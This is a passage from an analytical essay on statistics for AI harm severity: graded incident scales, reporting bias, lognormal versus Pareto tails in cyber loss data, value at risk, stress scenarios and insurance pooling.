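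The grades rank incidents by severity, so grade 4 is worse than grade 3, but they don't measure how much worse. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for using only the order, because precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They cite earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings.

Anyone who averages the grades is treating the steps between them as equal. Suppose each step means ten times as much harm, so that grade 1 is 1 unit, grade 2 is 10 units and grade 5 is 10,000 units. The grade is then one plus the base-10 logarithm of the harm, and averaging grades means averaging logarithms. An average grade of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean of 10 units. Compare two sets of a hundred incidents:

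| | All 100 at grade 2 | 99 at grade 1, one at grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Geometric mean of harm | 10 | 1.1 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 10,099 |

The second set has a much lower average grade but does ten times the harm. If each grade meant only twice as much harm as the one below, the totals would be 200 and 115, and the first set would be worse. The second set is worse only when each grade means more than about 4.25 times as much harm as the one below.

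If two sets have the same number of incidents, and one has at least as many as the other at or above every grade, its total harm is at least as high, however the grades convert into amounts of harm. Neither set here meets this condition, because the first has more incidents at grade 2 or above and the second has more at grade 5.

Grading errors also affect the two kinds of average very differently. If a thousand incidents all belong at grade 1 and the model puts one of them at grade 4, the average grade rises by 0.003. If each grade represents ten times the harm of the one below, the same error doubles the estimated total harm.

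All catastrophes get grade 5, however large they are, so the grades can't show how far the upper tail extends, let alone whether it is lognormal or Pareto.

### A different kind of concentration

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker's June 2026 data. Each incident has three grades for each kind of harm, one each for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred from the report. They measured concentration with versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Environmental harms were the most concentrated, followed by harms to infrastructure, property, physical safety and democracy. Giudici and colleagues suggest that these categories may warrant closer examination.

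The indices measure how unevenly the *number* of incidents is spread over the five grades. Unlike a high top-1% share, a high value does not mean that a few environmental incidents do most of the environmental harm. One of the indices, the relative distance-Gini, would equal 0.462 if every incident had the same grade for all three types of harm, whichever grade that was. Environmental harm scores 0.461, which implies that more than 99% of the incidents share one grade.

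That grade is evidently 1. Giudici and colleagues also calculate a score called AIH, which rises as more incidents fall into the higher grades. Environmental harm has the lowest AIH of the ten categories.

| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

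Values in one column rise as those in the other fall. Across all ten categories, a second concentration index ranks the harms in exactly the reverse order of their direct AIH scores. The categories ranked as most concentrated are therefore largely those in which most incidents did negligible harm. Given how the index works, the ranking deserves less weight than the warning from Giudici and colleagues that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, prevalence or importance, and that anyone setting priorities should also look at AIH and the incidents themselves.

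To find the top-1% share of harm, we would need to convert the grades into amounts, and the share would depend almost entirely on the conversion. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are at grade 1 and ten are at grade 5. If each grade represents ten times as much harm as the one below it, those ten did 86 times as much harm as the 1,166 combined, but if each grade represents twice as much, they did about a seventh as much.

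### Which incidents reach the database

MIT warns that the data have some sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. If people are more likely to report serious incidents, the average reported harm will be larger than the average of all harms, and the tail may look heavier too.

Suppose the chance that someone reports an incident doubles with each tenfold increase in its harm, x. The chance is then proportional to x^0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If the harms from all incidents have a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, the harms from reported incidents have α = 1.2, because multiplying the density by x^0.3 lowers the tail index by 0.3.

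For lognormal harms, the same pattern of reporting leaves σ unchanged and raises μ by 0.3σ². If σ = 2, both the geometric and the arithmetic mean are about 3.3 times too high. Both results break down where the chance of a report reaches 100%. A comparison between two systems would still be valid if both had the same σ and the same reporting, but comparisons over time are less reliable because reporting habits change.

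Suppose 1,000 minor incidents and ten severe ones occur in a year. If people report all the severe incidents and 5% of the minor ones, 17% of the reports are severe. If the same number of each occur the next year but people report 20% of the minor ones, the severe share falls to 5%, although the harm is the same. The number of severe incidents stays at ten, so it is the safer figure to track, ideally divided by how much people used the systems.

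### Cyber losses as a substitute

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes 132,126 cyber events between 2008 and 2020, using data that the company Advisen collected from news media, regulators and other public sources. Only 4,667 events, or 3.5%, had a recorded loss above zero. About 85% of these losses were under $2 million, but a few exceeded $1 billion.

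Cyber losses resemble AI harms in some ways. Both can result from software faults, leaks of private data and deliberate attacks, and a fault in a widely used product can hurt many organisations at once. But the cyber data record only financial losses, whereas many AI harms, such as discrimination or a death, have no agreed monetary value. More than 80% of the events were in the United States, and companies are reluctant to disclose incidents that might damage their reputation. The 3.5% of events with a known loss may also be unusually large ones.

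The data also combine very different events. The median loss was about $10,000 for cyber extortion but $30 million for digital breaches that hit many companies or people. Mixing such groups widens the overall distribution, so an AI system that causes mostly one kind of harm could have a much smaller σ.

Shevchenko and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve to the losses, with a mean of $16.8 million and a median of $108,000. The mean is about 156 times the median, so σ is √(2 ln 156), or 3.18. Their averages for the separate categories combine to a sample mean of $10.8 million, which is still about 100 times the fitted median.

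A σ of 3.18 is far higher than any in the AI cost data. For lognormal data with this σ, estimating the arithmetic mean takes about 2,400 times as many cases as estimating the geometric mean with the same precision, compared with 42 times for coding sessions.

It is harder to tell whether the losses are lognormal. In a Pareto tail with tail index α, each tenfold increase in the threshold divides the number of losses above it by 10^α. So we can estimate a local tail index between two thresholds a factor of ten apart by taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the percentage of losses above the lower threshold to the percentage above the higher one.

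| Threshold | Losses above it | Approximate number | Local tail index up to the next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 233 | log₁₀(5/1.4) = 0.55 |
| $100 million | 1.4% | 65 | log₁₀(1.4/0.17) = 0.92 |
| $1 billion | 0.17% | 8 | |

Both indices are below 1, which would mean an infinite mean if the index stayed there further into the tail. But a Pareto tail has a constant index, and here it rises. If the losses are independent, the rise is about 2.4 standard errors, which is decent evidence that the tail thins out as a lognormal tail does. The second index has a wide 95% interval, from about 0.6 to 1.2.

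### Lognormal losses or an infinite mean

Researchers using the same vendor's data have reached different conclusions. In *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management*, Chong, Feng and colleagues (2022) fitted the lognormal, the Pareto and the Weibull (another skewed distribution) to each of three sets of losses from one industry. The lognormal was the best fit for all three sets by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Its σ was between 2.9 and 3.3.

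I would not put much weight on this result, because the published AIC values don't match the samples the paper lists. For the smallest sample, which has 38 non-zero losses, the fitted lognormal should have an AIC of about 1,140, but the paper gives 16,086. The other two values are also much too large for their samples of 388 and 126 losses. Chong and colleagues also chose the lognormal only to illustrate a method for allocating a security budget, and they say that another distribution might fit better.

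*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) studied 3,792 losses and concluded that cyber losses are generally "of the infinite mean type". Its estimates of the tail index, α, were mostly below 0.5. They came from the Hill estimator, which divides each loss above a chosen threshold by that threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average. For a true Pareto tail, this gives an estimate of α.

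For lognormal data, the Hill estimator's result depends on the threshold. The table shows the estimates it would give for a very large sample from the lognormal curve that Shevchenko and colleagues fitted.

| Losses counted as the tail | Hill estimate of α | Number in a sample of 4,667 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.39 | 2,334 |
| Top 10% | 0.66 | 467 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 47 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.14 | 5 |

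This distribution has a finite mean, but the estimator would indicate an infinite one unless the researcher used only a handful of losses. We would expect an estimate below 0.5 from lognormal data with a low threshold. Malavasi and colleagues used low thresholds in their regression analysis, treating nearly all losses as part of the tail for every category except one.

The fitted lognormal also has a local tail index below 1 for all losses up to about $1 billion. Above that, it diverges slowly from a Pareto tail with α = 0.92. Of the losses over $1 billion, about 8% would exceed $10 billion under the lognormal and 12% under the Pareto. Telling the two apart reliably would take around 400 losses above $1 billion, but Advisen recorded only about eight in 13 years.

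Other work also leaves it uncertain whether losses have an infinite mean. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, cite studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, but add that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes a study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures. The estimated α was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant in only two.

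An earlier dataset had only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, so Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, added more than 150 smaller events, each with at least two victims, from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used the number of victims as a proxy for economic loss. A power law (a Pareto distribution) was statistically plausible, with events five to seven times rarer for each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to an α between 0.70 and 0.85.

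They then extrapolated that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data should occur about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The frequency matches a simple calculation in which an event that happens once in five years becomes about 6.4 times rarer with each of two tenfold increases in size. But the data contain no events near that size, and under a lognormal tail such an event could be much rarer. The number of victims is also only loosely related to losses. Three of the four known catastrophes were the top three events by victims, but the fourth ranked seventh.

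Real losses have some upper limit, so the true mean is finite, but its value depends on that limit. With α = 0.65, raising the assumed limit tenfold multiplies the expected loss by about 2.2, and the limit is hard to estimate from the loss data.

### What the geometric mean misses

Suppose harms follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 unit, and α falls from 1.5 to 1.1. The arithmetic mean, α/(α − 1), rises from 3 to 11, while the geometric mean, exp(1/α), rises from about 1.9 to about 2.5.

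| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1.2 times |
| Geometric mean | 1.95 | 2.48 | 1.3 times |
| Arithmetic mean | 3 | 11 | 3.7 times |
| Incidents above 100 units | 0.10% | 0.63% | 6.3 times |

Expected harm nearly quadruples, while the geometric mean rises by only 27%. A safety team could use the geometric mean to detect a change fairly quickly, with about 170 incidents from before it and 170 from after. But if the team took 27% as the increase in expected harm, it would greatly underestimate the increase. The sample arithmetic mean would not quickly correct this error, because it converges very slowly when α is close to 1.

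This example favours the geometric mean because the whole distribution changes. Suppose instead that 99% of incidents cost $10,000 on average, and the other 1% follow a Pareto tail that starts at $1 million. If the tail's α falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the expected cost per incident rises from about $40,000 to $120,000. The geometric mean rises by about 0.25%, which is too little for any realistic sample to detect.

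A falling incident rate can hide the problem further. If a developer halves incidents per million uses while α falls from 1.5 to 1.1, as in the table, expected harm per use rises by 83%. If we multiplied the incident rate by the geometric mean instead, we would estimate a 36% fall.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers have statistics designed for the upper tail. The 99% value at risk is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. It gives the loss for a fixed frequency, whereas a rate above a cut-off gives the frequency for a fixed loss. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

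In the Pareto example, when α falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the 99% value at risk rises from 22 to 66 units and the expected shortfall rises from 65 to 724. Value at risk marks only where the worst 1% of harms begins, so two systems can have the same value at risk even if one's worst harms are much larger.

The top-1% share is 1% of the expected shortfall, divided by the arithmetic mean. At α = 1.1 that is 7.24/11, or 66%. Unlike the share, expected shortfall is an amount, so it can show which of two systems has the worse tail.

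In the cyber data, this extra information depends heavily on a choice between models that the data can't settle. Under the fitted lognormal, the 99% value at risk is about $176 million and the expected shortfall is about $1.35 billion. A Pareto tail with α = 0.92, starting at the observed 1.4% of losses above $100 million, gives a fairly close value at risk of about $144 million but an infinite expected shortfall.

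### Stress scenarios when no distribution is defensible

In *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) responds to this problem by allowing evaluators to report value at risk or expected shortfall only if they can defend a loss distribution. Otherwise, they should describe a severe but plausible scenario, list its assumptions and work out the loss, without attaching a probability.

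Suppose an agent issues refunds of up to $200 each and can process 2,000 an hour. If a fault makes it approve every request and staff take five hours to notice, the company loses at most $2 million. We can calculate this without estimating σ or α. The same calculation shows that a cap of 500 refunds an hour would cut the maximum loss to $500,000.

Srivastava wants the scenarios to include the failure of a component shared by several systems, which can cause many losses at once. A low expected loss can't replace examining a scenario, and if nobody has examined a severe outcome, the evaluator must treat the question as unresolved. The framework also calculates expected loss separately for each way that harm can arise. For a technical failure, expected loss is the chance of the failure, times the chance that it leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. A good record on the first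 two factors provides no evidence about the third.

A record without catastrophes does not rule them out. If 299 independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 1%. On a scale where a grade-1 incident does 1 unit of harm and each grade does ten times as much as the one below, a grade-5 incident does 10,000 units. If none of 299 incidents reached grade 5, the true rate could still be 1%, and grade-5 incidents would then add 100 units to the average harm per incident.

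Scenarios cover only what their writers think of, and without probabilities a company can't easily decide how much to spend on prevention. They can also disagree widely. Henderson and colleagues note that earlier scenarios for extreme cyber events put losses anywhere from 0.2% to 2% of GDP. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions. Still, a reader can check a scenario's assumptions one by one, but not those behind an expected shortfall based on eight losses.

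### Whether the tail is getting heavier

Insurers worry that past data will understate future harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, estimates that AI incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. There have since been lawsuits over deaths.

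These cases are weak evidence of a heavier tail. The largest of n losses from a Pareto tail is typically proportional to n to the power 1/α, so record losses grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution stays the same. At α = 1.5, ten times as many incidents would make the largest loss about 4.6 times as large. To show that the tail is changing, we would need to compare the losses above a fixed amount in different years.

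Trout and colleagues base a better argument on what AI systems can now do. More capable agents do more consequential work, and some can find and exploit serious security flaws. More than 80% of deployments also depend on three providers of AI models, so one defect could affect many companies at once. Claims caused by the same faulty model would not be independent, so a thousand of them would be closer to one observation than to a thousand.

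A heavier tail would also undermine insurance, which works by pooling risks. Suppose two insurers each face a loss with a Pareto tail and split the total equally. Each then pays more than a large amount x roughly when either loss exceeds 2x. The chance of this is 2 × (2x)^(−α), or 2^(1 − α) times the original chance of exceeding x. Sharing therefore cuts the risk of a huge payment by about 30% at α = 1.5, but raises it by about 27% at α = 0.65.

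Chen and colleagues prove this for a broad class of infinite-mean losses, and prove a similar result for losses with a high enough upper limit. If AI harms had such a tail, insurers would have little reason to share the losses with one another. Trout and colleagues say only that the tail could become this heavy if companies make little effort to control it. They propose government backstops and other special arrangements for the largest risks.

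### Tracking ordinary harms

Most incidents are not catastrophes, and the people who deal with them need to know whether their work is helping. Geometric means and rates above a fixed cut-off are good ways to measure that.

Suppose a company handles about 300 incidents a month in which its agent damages a customer's files. Repair costs are lognormal with σ = 1.5. The company adds a backup step that cuts every repair cost by 30%, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it compares geometric means, it needs about 280 incidents from before the change and 280 from after, or roughly a month of each. If it compares arithmetic means, it needs about 1,050 of each, or three and a half months before and three and a half months after.

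If σ is the same before and after, the geometric mean also gives the right percentage saving in total costs. One enormous claim in the second month would barely affect it. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean for routine monitoring, provided that somebody at the company investigates the enormous claim separately.

For graded incidents, the rate at or above a chosen grade is better than an average because it doesn't assume how far apart the grades are. Srivastava recommends this for harms that have no natural unit. Reporting the rate at several grades also shows when minor incidents become rarer while serious ones become more common. Because of selective reporting, it also helps to give the number of incidents at each grade per million uses.

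These rates work best for grades that are fairly common. If 20% of incidents are at grade 2 or above, detecting a fall to 10% takes about 200 incidents in each period. The ten incidents at grade 5 for direct financial harm are 0.67% of the tracker's total. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 7,000 incidents in each period, more than four times as many as the whole database contained in June 2026.
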